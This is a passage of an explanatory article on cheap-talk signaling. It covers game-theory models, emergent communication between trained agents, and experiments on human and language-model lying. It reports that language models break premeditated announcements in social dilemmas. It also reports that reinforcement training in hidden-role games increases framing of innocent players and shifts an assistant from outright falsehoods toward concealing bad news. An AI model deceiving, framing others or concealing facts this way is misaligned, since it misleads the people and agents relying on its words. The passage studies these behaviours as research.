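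Start with 70 percent of senders honest and half of receivers following. Following pays, so more receivers do it. Once most receivers follow, lying pays, and honesty declines. Once most senders lie, receivers gain by doing the opposite, which in turn makes honesty pay. The populations end up where they began and go round again:

| Stage | Honest senders | Receivers who follow | Receiver's average payoff |
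|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers profit from honest messages | 64% | 64% | +0.08 |
| Senders profit from lies | 36% | 64% | −0.08 |
| Receivers profit by reversing the lies | 36% | 36% | +0.08 |
| Senders profit because receivers reject the truth | 64% | 36% | −0.08 |

Messages carry information at almost every moment, because the share of honest senders equals one half only twice in each loop. Gains and losses cancel over a full loop, so both sides average 0, as they would by babbling.

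Elliott Wagner proved a stronger result in *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012). In his zero-sum signaling game, behavior is chaotic, never converging or repeating in a regular loop, and some information keeps passing.

### How common is informative signaling?

Wagner studied a single game, while Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, searched thousands for equilibria in which the receiver acts on informative signals. Each game had three equally likely states, three acts for the receiver, and payoffs drawn at random from 0 to 99.

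They measured common interest as *C*, the share of pairs of acts on which the sender and receiver prefer the same act. Three acts make three pairs in each of the three states, or nine in all. *C* is 1 if the two players rank the acts the same way in every state, and 0 if their rankings are always reversed.

In tests of 1,500 games at each level of *C*, the share with an informative equilibrium of this kind rose steadily as *C* increased. It stayed below 100 percent even at *C* = 1, because in about one game in nine the same act is best in every state, so the receiver has nothing to learn. More surprisingly, a few games with *C* = 0 also had such an equilibrium.

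These games don't contradict the zero-sum proof, because *C* ignores the size of the payoffs. Every constant-sum game has *C* = 0, but so does the earlier settlement game, in which honest reports helped both players. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez give this example, with the sender's payoff first:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
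| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The two players rank the acts in opposite orders in every state, but in state 1 both get 5 from act 1, nearly as much as their best payoff of 6. In equilibrium, the sender uses one message in state 1, another in state 3, and either with equal probability in state 2. The receiver answers the first message with act 1. After the second, the receiver takes act 2 two thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise.

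After the first message, act 1 is safer for the receiver than act 3. Act 3 would earn the receiver 6 in state 1 but nothing in state 2, and the message might have come from state 2. The messages carry information, but neither player gains from it. The sender averages 3 and the receiver 3⅓, the same as if the receiver ignored all messages and always took act 1.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that signals can inform receivers in constant-sum equilibria. They also warn that an evolutionary process may not easily reach the equilibria they counted.

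### Negotiators without a language

From the mid-2010s, researchers trained neural networks, programs with many adjustable numerical settings, to communicate from scratch. The networks could send each other symbols, and only the reward determined what the symbols came to mean. The survey *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) translates the game theory term "cheap talk" as a channel that agents can learn to use, where sending a message does not itself reduce their reward, and "babbling" as a channel that they ignore.

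Most early experiments gave both agents the same reward. In *Emergent communication through negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) also tried selfish agents. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had its own hidden values for the three items. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

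In some runs the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others the proposals stayed hidden, and the agents could send only strings of arbitrary symbols. The table shows how much of the highest possible joint reward they obtained:

| Agents rewarded for | No communication | Visible proposals | Arbitrary symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own items | 77% | 87% | 75% |
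| The total for both | 95% | 93% | 99% |

Selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other took everything. Agents with a shared reward did best when they used symbols. The second agent described its values, and the first used them to work out a good division of the items. From these messages, a separate program could identify the second agent's value for an item 81 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for selfish agents and 20 percent by chance.

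Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, and cited Crawford and Sobel in support. But Crawford and Sobel ruled out communication only when interests differ enough. Cao and colleagues also suspected that selfish agents might do better if they met repeatedly and could punish each other.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) proposed a different explanation in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. Angeliki Lazaridou worked on both studies. When they reran the game without communication, the first agent took nearly everything, so it had no reason to help the other agent negotiate.

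To test this, they replaced the symbols with a much easier channel, where each agent could only reveal or hide parts of its proposal. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, while the first hid everything. The first agent therefore kept quiet because it had learned that this was more profitable, not because it had failed to learn how to communicate.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed the rules so that an agent had to repeat the other's last proposal exactly to reach a deal. Both agents now did badly without messages. Selfish agents learned to communicate with arbitrary symbols and both earned more as a result, though their behavior fluctuated and they still missed much of the possible reward.

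The new game is good evidence against the general claim that selfish agents can't learn cheap talk, but weaker evidence about what went wrong in 2018. Noukhovitch and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier result with symbols, in which the agents took turns winning everything, even with help from the original team. Their explanation fits their own version of the game better than it fits the original game.

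### Targets on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues also designed a game in which they could adjust the conflict directly. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver's target is a fixed number of degrees further around the circle. The receiver sees neither target and must guess a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between the guess and its own target.

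If the symbols carry no information, each agent's average loss is 90 degrees. The same guess is best for both agents when their targets are 0 degrees apart. When the targets are 180 degrees apart, the two losses always add up to 180 degrees, so the game is constant-sum.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tried seven separations, from 0 to 180 degrees, and found that the agents passed less information as the conflict grew. At 120 degrees, information transfer was erratic and negligible, and at 180 it disappeared after some early instability. In Wagner's model, by contrast, information keeps passing under full conflict. For each separation, they searched 100 combinations of training settings and reported the one with the lowest total loss. Their results therefore show that agents can learn to communicate despite a conflict, but not how often they will.

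The breakdown makes sense given what the sender would lose. A receiver that could work out the sender's target exactly would guess its own target and lose nothing. If the targets were 60 degrees apart, the sender would lose 60, which is less than the 90 it would lose by babbling. If they were 120 degrees apart, the sender would lose 120 and would prefer to babble. Each agent would lose only 60 if the receiver guessed halfway between those targets, but a receiver that knows its own target has no reason to do that.

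The agents usually did not settle on fixed strategies, even when their losses were steady. The circle may be part of the reason. A department that exaggerates in the budget game eventually reaches the highest possible claim, but a circle has no highest claim, so the sender can keep shifting its symbols and the receiver can keep correcting for the shift.

### When the receiver exploits the sender

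In another version of the circle game, the sender's message was a single number with some random variation, rather than a symbol. Total losses fell, which normally indicates better communication. But when the targets were 120 or 150 degrees apart, the receiver found its target almost exactly, and the sender usually lost close to the full 120 or 150, more than it would have lost by sending random numbers.

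Noukhovitch and colleagues call this "manipulation" and reserve "communication" for cases in which both agents benefit. "Manipulation" can mislead, because here the receiver exploited a sender that revealed too much. Neither agent held a false belief, so this is the opposite of deception as defined earlier.

A score based on total loss can't distinguish exploitation from an even split. When the targets are 120 degrees apart, losses of 120 and 0 have the same total as losses of 60 each. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest adding the squares of the two losses instead, which gives 14,400 when the sender is exploited and 7,200 for the even split, so the fairer outcome scores better. But when the agents stay silent and lose 90 each, the result is 16,200, so exploitation still scores better than silence. The researchers also recommend checking each agent's loss separately.

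The sender's incentives don't explain why it revealed information that was used against it. Exploitation became much less common when Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender learn the logarithm of its message's variance rather than the variance itself. The original sender had probably been slow to learn. When an agent reveals information against its own interests, the cause may therefore be poor learning rather than honesty.

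### Messages that affect nobody

Messages can also look informative without influencing the agent that receives them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on games with new random payoffs in every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged messages, and then acted at the same time. An agent's messages came to predict its own next action, which suggested that it was announcing its plans.

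Lowe and colleagues then trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery, so nobody could benefit from talking. The messages that agents tried to send still predicted their own actions just as well. For games with two actions per player, the score for this relationship was 0.20 with or without the replacement. In the normal version, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89 percent of test games, and in 99.9 percent when each player had eight actions.

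The relationship arose because Lowe and colleagues built each agent with a single network that chose both its message and its action. The features that distinguished one action from another therefore also affected the message. The relationship appeared even when they never trained the part of the network that produced messages. When they used separate networks for messages and actions, the score fell from 0.20 to 0.03.

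The agents also had little reason to listen, because they could predict each other's actions about as well from the payoffs alone. When Lowe and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed instead, the agents didn't learn to communicate, and in zero-sum games they cycled between actions.

The messages in the random games carried information by Skyrms's definition. But an experimenter can't tell from a record of messages and actions alone whether an agent is influencing anyone, let alone misleading them. To test for influence, the experimenter has to change the message and see whether the listener acts differently.

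### Learners in the budget game

*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) used the budget game, which has a complete theory to compare results against, unlike the games in these neural experiments. Its agents were simpler programs that keep a running estimate of what each choice earns. The need could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender and receiver learned together, experimenting less over time, in 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

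Nearly all the pairs reached an equilibrium or came very close, and the sender revealed less as its bias grew. In this version, babbling is the only equilibrium once the bias exceeds 0.3, slightly above the limit of 0.25 when need can take any value. Suppose a department with no need admits it and gets 0, while all the others get their average need of 0.6. The department with no need wants a budget equal to its bias, which is closer to 0 than to 0.6 only if the bias is below 0.3.

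At intermediate levels of bias, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or, when the sender was almost indifferent between the two, the second most informative. By contrast, learning always selected the most informative equilibrium in the model by Gordon and colleagues.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, obtained a very different result by changing the receiver. Their sender also learns by trial and error, but the receiver always knows the sender's current habits and responds as well as possible. With no bias, babbling does not last. If the sender uses one message slightly more often when the need is high, the receiver grants a slightly larger budget for that message. This rewards the habit, which grows stronger. In simulations with 21 possible needs, communication always achieved at least 98 percent of the possible benefit, but never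 all of it, partly because the sender's occasional experiments made the receiver cautious.

Calvano and colleagues proved that this process has no stable outcome when there is any positive bias. Even the equilibria of the original budget game are unstable. In their simulations, departments above some level of need all sent the same message. Departments below that level kept switching to the message of a slightly needier department, and the receiver kept adjusting for the exaggeration. At any given moment, these messages revealed almost the exact need, although their meanings kept changing. Both players did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

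Several differences between the two studies could explain why one found equilibria and the other found cycles. Condorelli and Furlan gradually reduced experimentation to zero, which eventually freezes both agents' habits, while Calvano and colleagues kept some experimentation going. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver also had to learn, whereas Calvano and colleagues' receiver adjusted to each round of inflation immediately, so it was never deceived about the sender's habits. Calvano and colleagues found similar results with a receiver that learns faster than the sender. A slower receiver would overpay until it caught up, much as the receivers in the prize game kept following messages after most senders had started to lie.

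Agents may also learn to do without signals. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi trained agents on the Sir Philip Sidney game of begging for food. Honest begging rarely emerged, and in most cases the agents learned to give and receive without any signal. But the reported results are for a recipient that is either always or never in need, so a signal could add no information. When need varies, giving to everyone can be a poor strategy. In the earlier example, where only a quarter of the children were needy, it would leave the parent worse off than giving to none.

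### Why these agents can't lie

Messages begin with no intrinsic meaning in the communication experiments above, as they do in the models in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. An agent can't lie when messages have no literal meaning. A department in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues exaggerates only relative to how others used the same symbol a little earlier.

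Agents trained from scratch by reward can still deceive, but only once the receiver has learned to respond to their messages, as in the false predator alarms that Skyrms and Barrett simulated. If the agents' interests conflict sharply from the start, they may never develop an honest code that the sender could exploit. In the circle game with targets 120 degrees apart, the receiver hardly relied on the sender's messages, so the sender had little opportunity to deceive.

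These agents' silence is therefore poor evidence of how a sender would treat a listener who already understood and believed its messages. A language model that has learned English from human writing can address such listeners before any training in a competitive game.

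## Do people and language models send the messages that theory predicts?

People come to a game with a shared language, so a receiver can believe the first message. Theory assumes that a selfish sender will exploit this whenever lying raises the sender's payoff, and that a rational receiver will account for it. In experiments, many people tell the truth even when it lowers their own payoff, and receivers trust messages more than they should.

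### How people weigh a lie

Uri Gneezy measured lying in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005). A sender saw two ways to divide money with a receiver, A and B, and told the receiver which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver, who never saw the amounts, then chose for both of them. A always paid the receiver more, so recommending B was a lie. Gneezy ran three versions with 75 pairs each. In the table, the sender's payoff comes first:

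| Option A | Option B | Senders who lied | People who chose B when dividing the money themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

In the first two versions, a successful lie earned the sender $1, and lying fell by about half when the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10. In the last two, the receiver's loss stayed at $10, and lying tripled when the sender's gain rose from $1 to $10. Receivers followed the message 78 percent of the time, so senders who cared only about money should have lied in every version.

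The last column comes from a separate group, who could impose a division without sending a message. Many of them also passed up the extra money, so some of Gneezy's honest senders may have disliked the outcome rather than the lie. Dividing the share of senders who lied by the share of the separate group who chose B gives 55, 40 and 58 percent, which vary much less than the raw lying rates. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik argued in 2009 that the data fit a simple account in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. Whatever their reasons, many people refuse a profitable lie that the receiver would probably believe.

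A true message can still be meant to deceive, though. Matthias Sutter later asked senders in a similar game what they expected to happen. Some had told the truth because they thought the receiver wouldn't believe it, as Kongming did with his campfires.

People also punish liars. Brandts and Charness, in *Truth or Consequences*, had one player announce a move before both players moved, then let the other player punish the first. Unfavorable moves drew more than twice as much punishment when they followed a false announcement. A sender who expects this knows that a false message can affect their payoff directly, which cheap-talk models rule out.

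### People say too much and believe too much

Gneezy's receivers didn't know what the sender stood to gain. In 2006, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang tested a version of the budget game, in which receivers do know. The fact was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver wanted to match the fact, while the sender wanted a higher number. With a bias of 2, a sender can credibly reveal at most whether the fact is 1. With a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling.

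Senders revealed less when the bias was larger, as theory predicts. But they revealed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Receivers also trusted messages too much in the experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer described earlier.

Cai and Wang explained this by assuming that players reason through only a limited number of steps, as Crawford did for the Normandy landings. A sender who expects the receiver to take the number literally adds the bias to the truth, and a receiver who expects this subtracts the bias. The messages are less vague than equilibrium requires, so they convey a good deal of information.

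### Language models in the budget game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender, without training them in the game. Four were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o, and four were newer reasoning models, such as GPT-5.5, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers gave each model the true need, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message. The experiment used 200 randomly drawn needs, five levels of bias and several wordings of the prompt, and produced 39,569 messages.

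The models mostly stated the true need plus their bias. With a need of 0.50 and a bias of 0.04, a typical message was 0.54. A program that had learned how each model's numbers related to the true needs then played the receiver. It could subtract the 0.04, so the exaggeration gained the sender almost nothing.

The table compares each model with the most informative equilibrium. It leaves out only Llama 3.3, which ignored the required format in 16 percent of its answers. The information score is 1 if the receiver can infer the sender's need exactly and 0 under babbling. The last two columns give the average loss of a credulous receiver, who grants exactly what the sender states, and of a rational receiver in equilibrium.

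| Bias | Information from models | Information in equilibrium | Credulous receiver's loss with these models | Rational receiver's loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0064 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 |

The models therefore revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. Like people, they revealed less as the bias grew, but the decline was much more gradual than theory predicts.

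A receiver who believed the messages would overpay by the bias every time and lose the square of the bias, just as if the sender had set the budget. In all four rows, this loss is smaller than a rational receiver's loss against an equilibrium sender, because small exaggerations do less harm than vagueness. But with a bias above about 0.29, a receiver who believed such messages would do worse than one who ignored them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested no bias above 0.12.

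### Is this honesty?

The message "0.54" is a lie if it means that the project needs 0.54. One version of the prompt told the models that accurate and honest communication was important, but this instruction made little difference. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of messages across all the basic wordings were within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias.

However, most messages were bare numbers, and the prompt described the receiver as about to choose a number between 0 and 1. A message of 0.54 may therefore have been a sincere request for that budget rather than a claim about the need. The experiment can't distinguish requests from claims because it never defined what a number literally meant.

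The message deceives a receiver who takes 0.54 as the true need, creating a false belief that benefits the sender, but a receiver who subtracts the bias learns the truth, as buyers did when every seller inflated its quality score by 2 points.

The models' frankness doesn't show that they put honesty ahead of payoff either. Adding exactly the bias is the best strategy against a receiver who believes the number, so a selfish sender who expected to be believed would do the same. Being vague would not have helped against the receiver in this experiment, because a sender who reveals everything loses only the square of its bias, and one who names a range loses more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make this point and conclude that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness would increase the sender's payoff.

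A follow-up experiment could tell the model that the receiver will subtract 0.04. A sender trying to get its preferred budget would then add 0.08, while one reporting the need with a fixed markup would still add 0.04.

### Could the models have played the equilibrium?

In another version of the prompt, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are. The reasoning models then named a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave correct boundaries to six decimal places in 80 percent of its messages.

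These models might have worked out the equilibrium or applied a memorized formula to whatever number they received. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave them a number of ranges two higher than the correct one, which is impossible in equilibrium. Despite the false hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a range from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of messages, while no other model did so in more than 2 percent. This is some evidence that Gemini checked the hint, but GPT-5.5's success with the correct number is hard to interpret.

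The first analysis of these messages got the result backwards. It classified GPT-5.5 as revealing very little because the program that decoded the messages read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the mistake by reading what the model had written.

Another study suggests that models may rarely misreport facts even when a false report could bring them money. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm with Llama 3.3 in every role. Two traders reported their positions to a manager who couldn't check them. When the manager used these reports to divide capital, the traders misreported in 4 of 1,200 decisions. When a fixed rule set their budgets and false reports gained them nothing, they misreported in 23. These counts are too small to show how incentives affect lying, and even when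 the manager used the reports, a false one wasn't guaranteed to bring a trader more capital.

The manager's messages were less informative than its decisions. When the head of the firm attached consequences to the traders' results, the average gap between the traders' allocations rose from 0.55 to 0.85 out of a pot of 2, yet only 0.3 percent of the manager's messages explicitly threatened to take capital away. Zhang and colleagues call this understatement rather than deception, which seems right because the manager left something out but said nothing false.

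### Promises over ten rounds

Language models are much less reliable about their own plans. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing earlier speakers' announcements, and then chose an action. Afterwards it saw everyone's actions and rated how much it trusted the others. Each group played 20 times.

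The table gives the percentage of announcements that each model broke when all five players were copies of it:

| Game | Rules for five players | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| El Farol bar | Going pays 10 if at most two go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49 | 37 | 99 |
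| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteers get 0 and the others 1; if nobody volunteers, everyone gets −5 | 29 | 62 | 66 |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish and keep them, unless the total exceeds 15 and everyone gets 0 | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Public goods | Keep or contribute each of 5 tokens; everyone shares 1.5 times the total contributed | 26 | 20 | 88 |
| Weakest link | Choose an effort from 0 to 5; get three times the lowest effort minus twice your own | 15 | 0 | 25 |

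Each model's honesty varied by game. Claude's actions never contradicted its messages in the weakest-link game, but they did 62 percent of the time in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama's rate ranged from 10 to 99 percent across games.

The models' private plans help distinguish a lie from a change of mind. Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if it differed from the plan. About 79 percent of the broken announcements across all 18 combinations of model and game were premeditated. In the diner's dilemma, the figure was at least 98 percent for every model. But it was only 4.5 percent for GPT in the volunteer's dilemma. When GPT broke an announcement in that game, it had usually planned to do what it announced.

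The experiment made such plans more likely. The prompt told each model to maximize its outcome and asked it in private what it would do and what it would say. The experiment then showed the model this plan again before it made its announcement and before it acted. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may also not reflect the process that produced the choice.

Some models broke fewer announcements over time. In the public goods game, GPT broke 97 percent of its announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last, while Claude went from 100 percent to 8 percent. GPT became honest mainly because it stopped promising anything. Its average payoff ended at 5.03, barely above the 5 that everyone gets when nobody contributes. Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which corresponds to an average contribution of about two tokens, so Claude cooperated more as it became more honest.

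GPT broke at least 90 percent of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma. In the volunteer's dilemma, the share it broke rose from 10 percent to about a third.

### The Llamas that ordered the cheap dish

In the diner's dilemma, the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, and the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Ordering the expensive dish adds only 1.2 to your share of the bill, so it is better for you whatever the others do. But if everyone orders it, each diner gets 2, instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap dish.

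GPT and Llama broke nearly all of their announcements in this game. The GPTs mostly announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2 each. The Llamas announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and got 2.99. This was the generous promise from the earlier comparison of definitions, repeated by five players for ten rounds. The Llamas wrote down these plans in advance, so their announcements were lies. The lies left nobody worse off, but the Llamas still gave each other an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5.

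The Llamas did badly when Shi and colleagues mixed the models. A single Llama that spoke first among four GPTs averaged 0.82, while the GPTs averaged 2.37. Among four Claudes, the Llama got 0.02 and the Claudes got 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. But a Claude among GPTs got 2, the same as the GPTs.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models interpret the announcements. They suggest that Llama treats them as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others announce it, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This is plausible, but their measure of who follows whom doesn't clearly support it. Llama's orders matched the Claude models' announcements 55 percent of the time, while the Claude models' orders matched Llama's announcements 80 percent of the time.

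Perhaps Llama is just more inclined to order the cheap dish. The payoffs imply that the lone Llama ordered it in about half of its rounds with the Claudes and a third of those with the GPTs, while the others almost always ordered the expensive one. Neither explanation accounts for why the Llamas averaged 4.38 and the GPTs only 1.53 when two Llamas played with three GPTs. The gaps in the other five games were also smaller or less consistent, so these results don't show that one model will generally exploit another.

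### Who gains from a broken promise?

Four of the same researchers had already studied single rounds of these games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told a model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. They tested nine models on the possible combinations of announcements in groups of three, four and five. On average, the models departed from their announcements 56.6 percent of the time, ranging from 29 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

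These figures sound worse than they are, because the models hadn't chosen the announcements. A player that ignores its own announcement and picks the best response to everyone else's will depart from an assigned announcement half the time when there are two options and five sixths of the time when there are six, or 67 percent on average across the six games. GPT-5-mini's overall rate was 66.7 percent. A model that departs from an announcement it didn't choose may be breaking a commitment, but it isn't lying in the sense of saying something it believes false.

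The study is more useful for showing who benefits. It classified each departure by its effect on the player and on the group, assuming that the others did what they had announced. The percentages show how often models took each kind of opportunity when it was available:

| Effect of the broken promise | Example | How often models took it |
|---|---|---|
| Player gains, group no worse off | Going to a bar that still has room | 73% |
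| Player gains, group loses | Ordering the expensive dish | 38% |
| Player doesn't gain, group does | Catching fewer fish so that the lake survives | 28% |
| Neither gains | Going to a bar that is already full | 19% |

The models were therefore about twice as likely to break a promise for their own benefit when the group didn't suffer. Individual models differed widely from this average. In the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, breaking a promise for profit always hurts the group, and GPT-5 did it at every opportunity in groups of five. Llama 3.3 did it at only about a fifth of the opportunities in the diner's dilemma. When its assigned announcement was the expensive dish, it ordered the cheap one every time. It is older than the Llama in the ten-round experiment, but its behavior fits the idea that Llama models tend to order the cheap dish whatever anyone announces.

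Shi and colleagues also had another model read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. Most showed little or no sign that the player had noticed the inconsistency. Rates of premeditation were high in the ten-round games, but there each model had to state in advance what it would say and what it would do. In the single-round games, a model had to give only an action and a brief explanation, so it had no particular reason to mention an announcement that somebody else had written for it.

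### Do models break the promises that theory calls worthless?

The next table applies Farrell and Rabin's two tests for credible promises to the most natural promise in each game. It assumes that one player speaks and the others choose their best responses. In the first two games, selfish listeners do best by ordering the expensive dish or keeping their tokens even if they believe the promise, so a liar gains only if some of them cooperate in return. The last two columns average broken announcements across all three models in the ten-round experiment.

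| Promise | Worth keeping if believed? | Does a liar gain from belief? | Broken in first round | Broken in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll order the cheap dish" | No | Only if others return the favor | 95% | 74% |
| "I'll contribute my tokens" | No | Only if others return the favor | 95% | 44% |
| "I'll catch three fish" | Yes | No | 71% | 46% |
| "I'm going to the bar" | Yes | No | 62% | 62% |
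| "I'll volunteer" | Yes | No | 56% | 52% |
| "I'll make a full effort" | Yes | No | 43% | 13% |

In the first round, the ranking of games by how often models broke their announcements fits the theory well. Models broke nearly all of their announcements in the two games where the natural promise is worthless, and the fewest in the weakest-link game. In that game, a player who secretly plans low effort gains nothing when the others work harder, and so has no reason to mislead them. The students in Charness's experiment likewise kept most of their promises in the stag hunt and few in the prisoner's dilemma.

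Over all ten rounds, the public goods game drops to fifth place, largely because GPT stopped promising to contribute. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts what players will do when listeners ignore messages, but not which messages they will send. A speaker who will be ignored gains nothing by saying "I'll contribute" instead of admitting to keeping everything.

The volunteer's dilemma is a more serious disagreement. A lone promise to volunteer passes both tests, since a speaker who is believed and then breaks it leaves everyone, including themselves, with −5. But once a second player has promised too, each can gain 1 by leaving the job to the other. The tests miss this problem because they were written for a single speaker. It seems to explain the first round, when no Claude or Llama player volunteered in any of the 20 games, although 60 percent of the Claude players and 98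 percent of the Llama players had said they would.

In the El Farol bar game, nearly every Llama player announced that it would go to the bar and then stayed home. These players earned about 0 on average, although two of them could have earned 10 each, so temptation can't explain their behavior. Without Llama, the average rate of broken announcements in that game falls from 62 to 43 percent. The tests assume that players understand their own interests, but a model that misplays the game will break credible promises as readily as worthless ones.

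The ranking also depends on who writes the promises. In the single-round study, the researchers assigned them, and the nine models broke about 60 percent of them in the five-player weakest-link game. A player's best effort in that game is the lowest effort anyone else has announced, which usually differs from the player's own assigned number. Models that chose their own announcements could pick promises they had reason to keep.

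## What does training language models in competitive games do to their lying?

The language models that broke so many promises in the diner's dilemma had not trained on that game. Training might make such models lie more, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins, or less, if getting caught lying loses games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that after training to win, their model told fewer lies that other players could check and more that they couldn't.

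### Training only to win

He and colleagues trained on three hidden-role games. In Werewolves, two werewolves hide among four villagers. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two others hold a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner", and everyone has to describe their word without naming it. In Insider, one player already knows the word that the others are trying to guess, and wins by escaping detection afterwards. Members of a side win or lose together, and one side's win is the other's loss. (Insider is a partial exception, because everyone loses if nobody guesses the word.)

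Most of the results on deception come from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. It first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. Then, during reinforcement learning, it played one seat, frozen copies of itself played its teammates, and a stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, played all the opponents. The reward depended only on winning or losing, apart from a penalty for answers the game couldn't parse. The model played each starting position eight times, and each update made its turns from the more successful games more likely.

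After 180 updates, its win rate had risen from 57 to 81 percent in the training games, and from 40 to 54 percent in three similar games that it had never trained on. He and colleagues then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label its speeches in all six games. The labeler knew every player's role but not the stage of training:

| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
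|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden players' speeches that frame a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Hidden players' speeches that state a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Hidden players' speeches with a white lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Hidden side's wins against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side's wins against a new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority side's wins against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
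| Majority side's wins against a new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |

A known falsehood here is a false statement about the facts of the game, which other players can often check against the record. Framing means accusing someone the speaker knows to be innocent, and players can seldom use the record to disprove an accusation. He and colleagues think this difference explains the shift. Their explanation also fits the earlier model of audits, in which liars gain less when receivers are more likely to check.

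Framing another player is still usually lying. For example, a werewolf who calls a villager a werewolf has been told that the accusation is false. But some accusations aren't literally false, such as a spy's remark that "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious".

He and colleagues conclude that training changed how the hidden players deceived rather than how much. The rates of the three kinds of speech add up to 45, 48 and 50 percent at the last three stages, which roughly fits that conclusion, although a speech of more than one kind can be counted more than once. The falsehood figures leave out Undercover. After 180 updates, hidden players in that game described the other side's word as their own in half of their speeches, so including it would shrink the decline in falsehoods and might reverse it. The labels also come from a single training run. He and colleagues repeated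 the training ten times with a lighter method but did not report rates of framing or falsehoods for those runs.

The reward for winning encouraged werewolves to frame others, but it also encouraged players on the majority side to be open and honest with each other. In Werewolves, the Seer, who learns one player's role each night, revealed an inspection in 63 percent of speeches, up from 35 percent. Villagers voted unanimously in 64 percent of rounds, also up from 35 percent.

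Hidden players also learned to repeat what others had just said. In Chameleon, a game not used in training, the Chameleon has to hide among players who know a secret word. In one game, it copied another player's clue, "wool", and then repeated the other side's accusation of an innocent player almost word for word. Everyone voted for the innocent player, and the Chameleon won. This copying is a crude version of the strategy recommended by the theory of Mafia, which is to act just as a citizen would. After 120 updates, nearly half of the hidden players' speeches copied an opponent, but only 3 percent did after 240.

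A separate test used conversations in which an assistant had a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper. After 240 reinforcement learning updates, outright false answers fell from 47 to 31 percent, but concealment and evasion rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

### Learning to fool one listener

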